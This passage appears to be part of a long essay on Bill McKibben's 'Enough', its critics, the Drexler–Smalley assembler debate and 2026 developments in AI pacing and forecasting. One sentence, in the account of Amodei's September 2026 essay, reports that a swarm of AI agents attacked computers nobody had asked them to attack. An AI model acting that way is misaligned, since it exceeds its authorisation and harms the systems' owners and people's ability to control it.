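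Brown and Duguid meant this example to calm people down, but it supports McKibben's argument at least as much as theirs. It suggests that free societies can obstruct a profitable technology without a world government, though in this case only partly, since farmers in the Americas kept planting modified crops. The protesters also succeeded because they were alarmed, so their success is an odd reason for Joy to be less alarmed.

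The two critics answered Joy more directly on self-replication. They argued that a replicator depends on its surroundings, just as a virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. Artificial replicators would start out feeble and survive only in special conditions that people could control. The critics also warned against exaggeration, noting that Malthus's false alarm about population had helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor. Joy could reply that societies usually learn from accidents, but that a replicator might not give anyone the chance. The critics' confidence about robots has held up less well. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and cited experts at a conference in 2000 who had rated the chance of robots displacing humanity at zero on a scale of five.

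Kurzweil's objections were broader. In *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, his written answers for the cathedral panel, Kurzweil (2001) imagined offering people in the eighteenth century a preview of the twentieth, including 100 million deaths in two world wars. He suggested they might well have sided with McKibben and asked to stop. In that case, he said, life expectancy would have stayed at about 35, and most people would have remained poor, sick and exhausted. He thought a ban now would do similar harm to cancer patients and to billions of people in poverty.

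He added that a ban would need a "totalitarian government" and would push the work underground, where nobody could regulate it. These objections are compatible, because a weakly enforced ban would drive research into hiding, while a ban strong enough to find it might be intolerable. But many bans fall between these extremes. Dozens of countries, including many democracies, now forbid germline engineering, the main target of *Enough*. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, his colleagues condemned him and a court sent him to prison. The ban didn't prevent his experiment, but no germline engineering industry has developed since.

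Kurzweil also denied that anyone could single out nanotechnology for a ban, because it is simply where all miniaturisation leads. He reckoned that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each linear dimension every decade. At that rate the time needed to go from parts 100 nanometres across to parts one nanometre across is

10 × ln(100) / ln(5.6) ≈ 27 years

Starting in 2001, that would be about 2028. But a transistor a few nanometres wide is not an assembler, because it can't pick up atoms or make another transistor, and scientists have separate reasons to doubt that assemblers are possible. A government could allow chips to shrink as far as physics permits and still prohibit machines that copy themselves in the open. So Kurzweil's argument fails against a narrow ban on replicators, the machines Joy feared most. It is much stronger for AI, because every company wants cleverer software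 and there is no obvious line between useful and dangerous software.

He proposed a programme of defensive research instead of a ban, with a budget equal to those of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health combined. Every dollar spent on new technology would be matched by one spent on protection against it. His evidence was that computer viruses, which also copy themselves, did only a small fraction as much harm as computers did good. He acknowledged that such viruses rarely kill anyone, but expected people to respond far more seriously to replicators that did. But defenders of computers mostly learn from attacks that have already succeeded. Equal spending also gives equal protection only if defence costs no more than attack, and Joy thought it cost far more.

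The physicist Richard Jones, in *Not Enough (Yet)*, was a friendlier critic. He found *Enough* compelling, shared its dislike of the posthuman future, and disagreed with McKibben only about relinquishment. Citing the scientist Vaclav Smil, he pointed out that farming without artificial nitrogen fertiliser could feed only 40% of the world's people at average diets, or 50% if everyone ate frugally. He added that he and McKibben could eat very pleasantly from traditional farms, but most city dwellers could not.

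Fertiliser is an old technology, and McKibben was asking people to stop where they were, not to go back. Jones's next argument is stronger. Present technology runs on fossil fuel and pollutes rivers, so the world can't safely stay where it is. It needs clean energy, clean water and better medicine, and Jones expected nanotechnology to help with all of them. McKibben's best answer is to be more selective than his title suggests. Better solar panels and water filters don't require self-copying machines or superhuman minds, and he has spent much of his life since *Enough* campaigning for clean power. But that answer commits him to judging technologies one at a time, as the Amish do, so "enough" is no longer a single limit that is obvious to everyone.

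### September 2026

Joy complained in 2000 that many people who knew about the dangers seemed "strangely silent". That changed in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

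A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had voiced support, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

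Amodei was not proposing relinquishment. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hoped AI would cure most major diseases within ten years. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he took Kurzweil's point about suffering seriously. He also thought American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China, a rival he believed might not slow down at all. Joy, writing in 2000, had taken some comfort from the absence of an implacable enemy.

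Others distrusted the offer. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know the offer was a bid to capture the regulators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning.

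McKibben (2026) responded on 15 September in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*. He called the announcements a "sudden, coordinated bout of cold feet", but was more hopeful than the phrase suggests. In forty years of fighting over the climate, he had never seen an industry's leaders do such a thing, so he thought nobody should dismiss it. He credited citizens who had resisted data centres and "the courage of a few kids in the AI industry". He suggested that Senator Bernie Sanders had been right to call for a moratorium, and drafted a speech for any Democrat willing to take on AI and climate change together. By October he was writing of good reasons to "pull the plug".

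Joy feared technologies that would need only knowledge, not large facilities, but the most advanced AI has turned out to need vast buildings and a great deal of electricity. McKibben quotes a Bloomberg forecast that by 2035 American data centres will burn an extra 15 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day, more than all but four countries now use. The fight over data centres gives McKibben an advantage Joy didn't expect to have, because neighbours and inspectors can find such buildings and a town can refuse them permits. The advantage is only partial, because a finished AI model is a file, and anyone who steals it can copy it.

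The slowdown has so far been slight. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and he outlined a law that would go further. One provision would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next ones. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

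Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed Amodei's view that states should stay free to pass stricter laws, but found Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted a real pause as soon as possible, to allow time for a deal with China. Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to try a 14-day wait, which he estimated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if companies kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. The company had also chosen to put off one large training run by six weeks, which Lifland's model suggested would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

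## Whether McKibben trusted the forecasts too much

McKibben disagrees with the forecasters about what people should want, but he mostly accepts their predictions. His urgency depends on those predictions, since he writes that his own generation happens to be alive when technological growth "spikes". According to the Texas Observer, he also relies heavily on the idea of "the knee of the curve", the bend after which growth "starts to go faster than human beings alone can manage".

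James McWilliams, who wrote that review, said such sentences annoy historians. Every generation has believed that it lived at a special moment, usually a doomed one, and most have outlived their predictions. Mathematics also supports his suspicion, because an exponential curve has no knee. It grows by the same proportion in every period, so it appears to bend sharply just before the graph ends, whatever the end date. Anyone who plotted computing speeds in 1950 would have seen a bend just before 1950.

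But the prediction McKibben cares about doesn't depend on the shape of a graph. If machines ever become able to do most human mental work, the generation alive at the time will be right to say it is living through that change, even though earlier generations were wrong to say so. McWilliams partly accepted this. He thought the chances of McKibben's predictions coming true might be slim, but he said McKibben was "hardly crying wolf" and praised him for taking seriously the word "may" in a critic's claim that genetic enhancement "may never be possible".

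### An unnamed enthusiast

The toughest review of McKibben's account of nanotechnology appeared in June 2004 in Small Times, a trade magazine for the field (Semiconductor Digest hosts it online). The reviewer called *Enough* an important book and trusted what it said about genetics, but found its treatment of nanotechnology "heavy on scary nanoboos and breathless Foresight forecasts". (Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies.) McKibben calls the assembler "the mechanical equivalent of germline engineering", but the reviewer objected that scientists had already done germline engineering in animals, while assemblers "occupy the imagination only". The reviewer also objected that McKibben implied assemblers were a matter of time unless people held back, and didn't tell readers that many researchers dismissed the idea.

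The reviewer's best example is a man McKibben calls only a "nanotech enthusiast", who has drawn up plans to replace blood circulation with tiny robot tankers, so that the heart would no longer beat. When someone asks whether he would miss the sound, he says it keeps him up at night. The reviewer followed a footnote to a July 2002 New York Times article about a Foresight meeting and identified the man as Chris Phoenix, a software developer who later helped run the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The reviewer thought McKibben had made Phoenix look like "a freak doubling as the norm in nanotech". McKibben could instead have written about Samuel Stupp of Northwestern University, whose team was developing a nanofibre scaffold to help damaged nerves grow.

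A trade magazine has an obvious interest in separating its industry from runaway robots, and Stupp's nanofibres have little to do with McKibben's subject, a technology that might abolish work. The complaint that McKibben left out the doubters is much harder to answer, because they were easy to find. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* included two of the main objections to assemblers in 1997, and a Nobel laureate repeated them in Scientific American in September 2001, a year and a half before *Enough* came out. McKibben can ask what life with assemblers would be like even if they are unlikely, but his claim that readers have to decide now depends on assemblers being likely.

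### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The laureate was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won his prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and replied, "The simple answer is never".

Smalley argued in the article that every bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a robot that puts one atom in place must also control its neighbours, and it would need an arm for each of them. He said the arms wouldn't fit in the space available, about a nanometre across, because their fingers would themselves consist of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom would bond to the fingers holding it, so the robot often couldn't let go in the right spot. He thought no design could avoid either problem.

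Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented it and three further letters in Chemical & Engineering News. Drexler said Smalley had refuted a machine nobody had proposed. He argued that an assembler would move reactive molecules rather than loose atoms, and that it would need no fingers to hold the atoms inside a molecule because they are already bonded to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

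Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work only in water and that biology can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He argued that the assembler would either have to work in water, which would limit it to a few products, or need a dry chemistry "that has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler chose the dry chemistry and described a desktop factory in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together under a computer's control. Since the molecules would meet only where the machine put them, most unwanted reactions would never start, and if a combination gave the wrong product, engineers would choose another. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, much as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He expected the list of reliable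 reactions to be very short, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

Drexler made the stronger argument about fingers, and Smalley soon moved on to enzymes. The New Atlantis judged in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. But the machine he was defending existed only in calculations, and it could still fail for reasons his critics hadn't thought of.

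The exchange came too late for McKibben to use. Drexler now said that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", although they could build more factories. McKibben had written that with a programmable assembler "you really would be able to build anything", but Drexler later told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that his proposal did not include a machine able to make any possible object. McKibben had some excuse, because the idea of swarms came from Drexler's own 1986 book.

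### The record to December 2026

Nobody has built an assembler. Ventura (2026), though sympathetic to Drexler, still calls the molecular factory "a long-term goal" in *Engines of Creation at 40*. But chemists have begun to do the kind of dry, mechanical chemistry that Smalley doubted.

The most advanced work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from a banknote printer and the Canadian government. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues reversed this arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). They fixed tall molecules to a surface and moved a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule could both image the chip and work on it as a tool.

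In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used these tools to put pairs of carbon atoms on the chip. They first knocked two hydrogen atoms off the silicon to make a reactive spot, and removed the iodine atom that capped the tool. Then they switched off the voltage and brought the chip and the tool together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the two apart, the carbon usually stayed on the chip. For this reaction, at least, the fingers were not too sticky, even though the team calculated that the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the chip differed in strength by only about 1%.

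The simplest step worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team then built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, and by the last step the success rate had fallen to 84%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four without a mistake is

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70

At a 93% success rate per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. A factory would therefore have to catch and correct its errors, and the Ottawa team has made a small start on this. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) also removed single silicon atoms. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics, the team's redesigned tool succeeded in all 163 trials, and the team used another operation to remove a stray atom.

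Biostasis agrees with Drexler that such chemistry is possible, but says the experiments "do not constitute a molecular assembler". They take place in a vacuum at −196°C or colder, the tools change with use, and the longest carbon chain so far has four atoms. Smalley's "never" looks too strong as a claim about chemistry, but Small Times was right that McKibben shouldn't have treated assemblers as inevitable.

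Drexler's range of dates runs to 2036, so he could still be right. Kurzweil's dates have already slipped. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected molecular assembly to provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. According to the Cato Institute, he predicted in his 2024 book that people would start rebuilding their bodies and brains molecule by molecule in another "decade or two".

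Artificial intelligence has advanced much faster, and it may now help the chemists. *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (AZoNano, September 2026) described an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can handle single molecules. The system spent more than 25 hours moving them one at a time to build a structure with electronic properties chosen in advance (Adrien, 2026, *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*).

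AI is also speeding up its own development. By November 2026 the research group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by that date below 4%.

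They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts deserve some caution, because the group has also erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was only about 65% as fast as in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

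Kurzweil predicted human-level machines for 2029 and Moravec for 2040. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, Kurzweil's date was close and Moravec's was too late. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI system that does excellent research may still be bad at things people find easy. But both men's forecasts for AI were far better than Kurzweil's for nanotechnology.

They were less successful in predicting how it would happen. Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain's design using microscopic robots, and Moravec wanted to work up from lizard-like machines to ones that could reason. Engineers instead built large neural networks that learned from huge amounts of text, images and practice problems. Chatbots could write essays before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen, the reverse of the order Moravec expected. But Kurzweil and Moravec were right that cheap computing would make the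 difference. By the early 2020s, a graphics card costing about $1,000 could carry out more than 100 trillion simple operations a second, the number Moravec thought a brain required.

The reliance on learning also helps to explain why AI progressed so much further than assemblers. An AI company can often improve its product by adding chips and data, whereas the Ottawa chemists have to design each tool and test each reaction. In a line the Texas Observer quotes, McKibben wrote that the technologies he covered were "racing towards some murky convergence", but he would have done better to judge them separately.

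The critics who doubted McKibben about AI have proved less accurate. Steven Martinovich, in The Christian Science Monitor, thought McKibben painted a "not particularly convincing picture" of machines that surpass the human brain and supplant humanity. He gave no technical reason. Machines have not supplanted humanity, but they now surpass most people at a great deal of mental work, so that part of the picture has become much more convincing. McKibben's remark about a spike has also held up well for AI, whether or not it makes sense to speak of a knee in a curve.

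McKibben's fiercest critic, the libertarian science writer Ronald Bailey, never challenged his trust in the forecasts. In Reason's *Enough Already*, Bailey mentions nanotechnology and robotics once and then argues almost entirely about genes. He even relies on "the rapid pace of technological change" to predict that genetic enhancement will become cheap. His main answer to McKibben is that people who dislike a technology can refuse it and should leave others alone. This is reasonable for enhancing one's own children, but it works much less well for intelligent machines, because someone who never uses an AI system can still lose her job to one.

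### McKibben's return to AI in *Falter*

When McKibben returned to AI in *Falter* (2019), he no longer counted nanotechnology among the great threats. He kept the argument about meaning but was guarded about catastrophe, saying in The Intercept's *Bill McKibben on How Climate Crises and New Technologies Will Change* that fears of intelligent machines getting out of hand "may or may not be real".

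He also paid more attention to jobs. In Democracy Now!'s *Climate Change, Artificial Intelligence & Genetic Engineering Threaten to Destroy Humanity* (2019), he asked what automation would do to people's livelihoods and suggested that part of the answer could be the guaranteed federal job in the Green New Deal, a proposed programme of climate and economic reform. By then he had spent years organising climate protests, and according to Kirkus Reviews (2019), he recommended nonviolent resistance to both AI and gene editing.

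McKibben was vaguer about whose forecasts he trusted. He told Democracy Now! in 2019 that computers might outthink people within "10, 20, 30 years", and credited this only to "the scientists who talk about this". The Kirkus Reviews critic found him less persuasive on AI and gene editing than on the climate, mainly because he relied on newspapers and popular magazines instead of scientific studies. Small Times had made much the same complaint fifteen years earlier. Even so, his range of 2029 to 2049 was sensible at the time, and it now looks slow.

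When Scientific American asked whether he was being too alarmist, McKibben replied that people had said the same about his climate warnings for years, and that he wished they had been right. The comparison is only partly fair, because scientists had been measuring rising carbon dioxide for three decades when he published *The End of Nature* in 1989, and nobody had comparable measurements of progress toward an assembler in 2003. AI in 2019 fell in between. Researchers could measure how quickly it was improving but had no good theory of where the improvement would lead.

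He also made his own prediction, telling Democracy Now! that people are "funny and kind and capable of great love" and that machines never will be. He gave no evidence. Chatbots already write jokes that people laugh at, but whether a machine could love depends on whether it can feel, and faster progress on research tasks does little to settle that.
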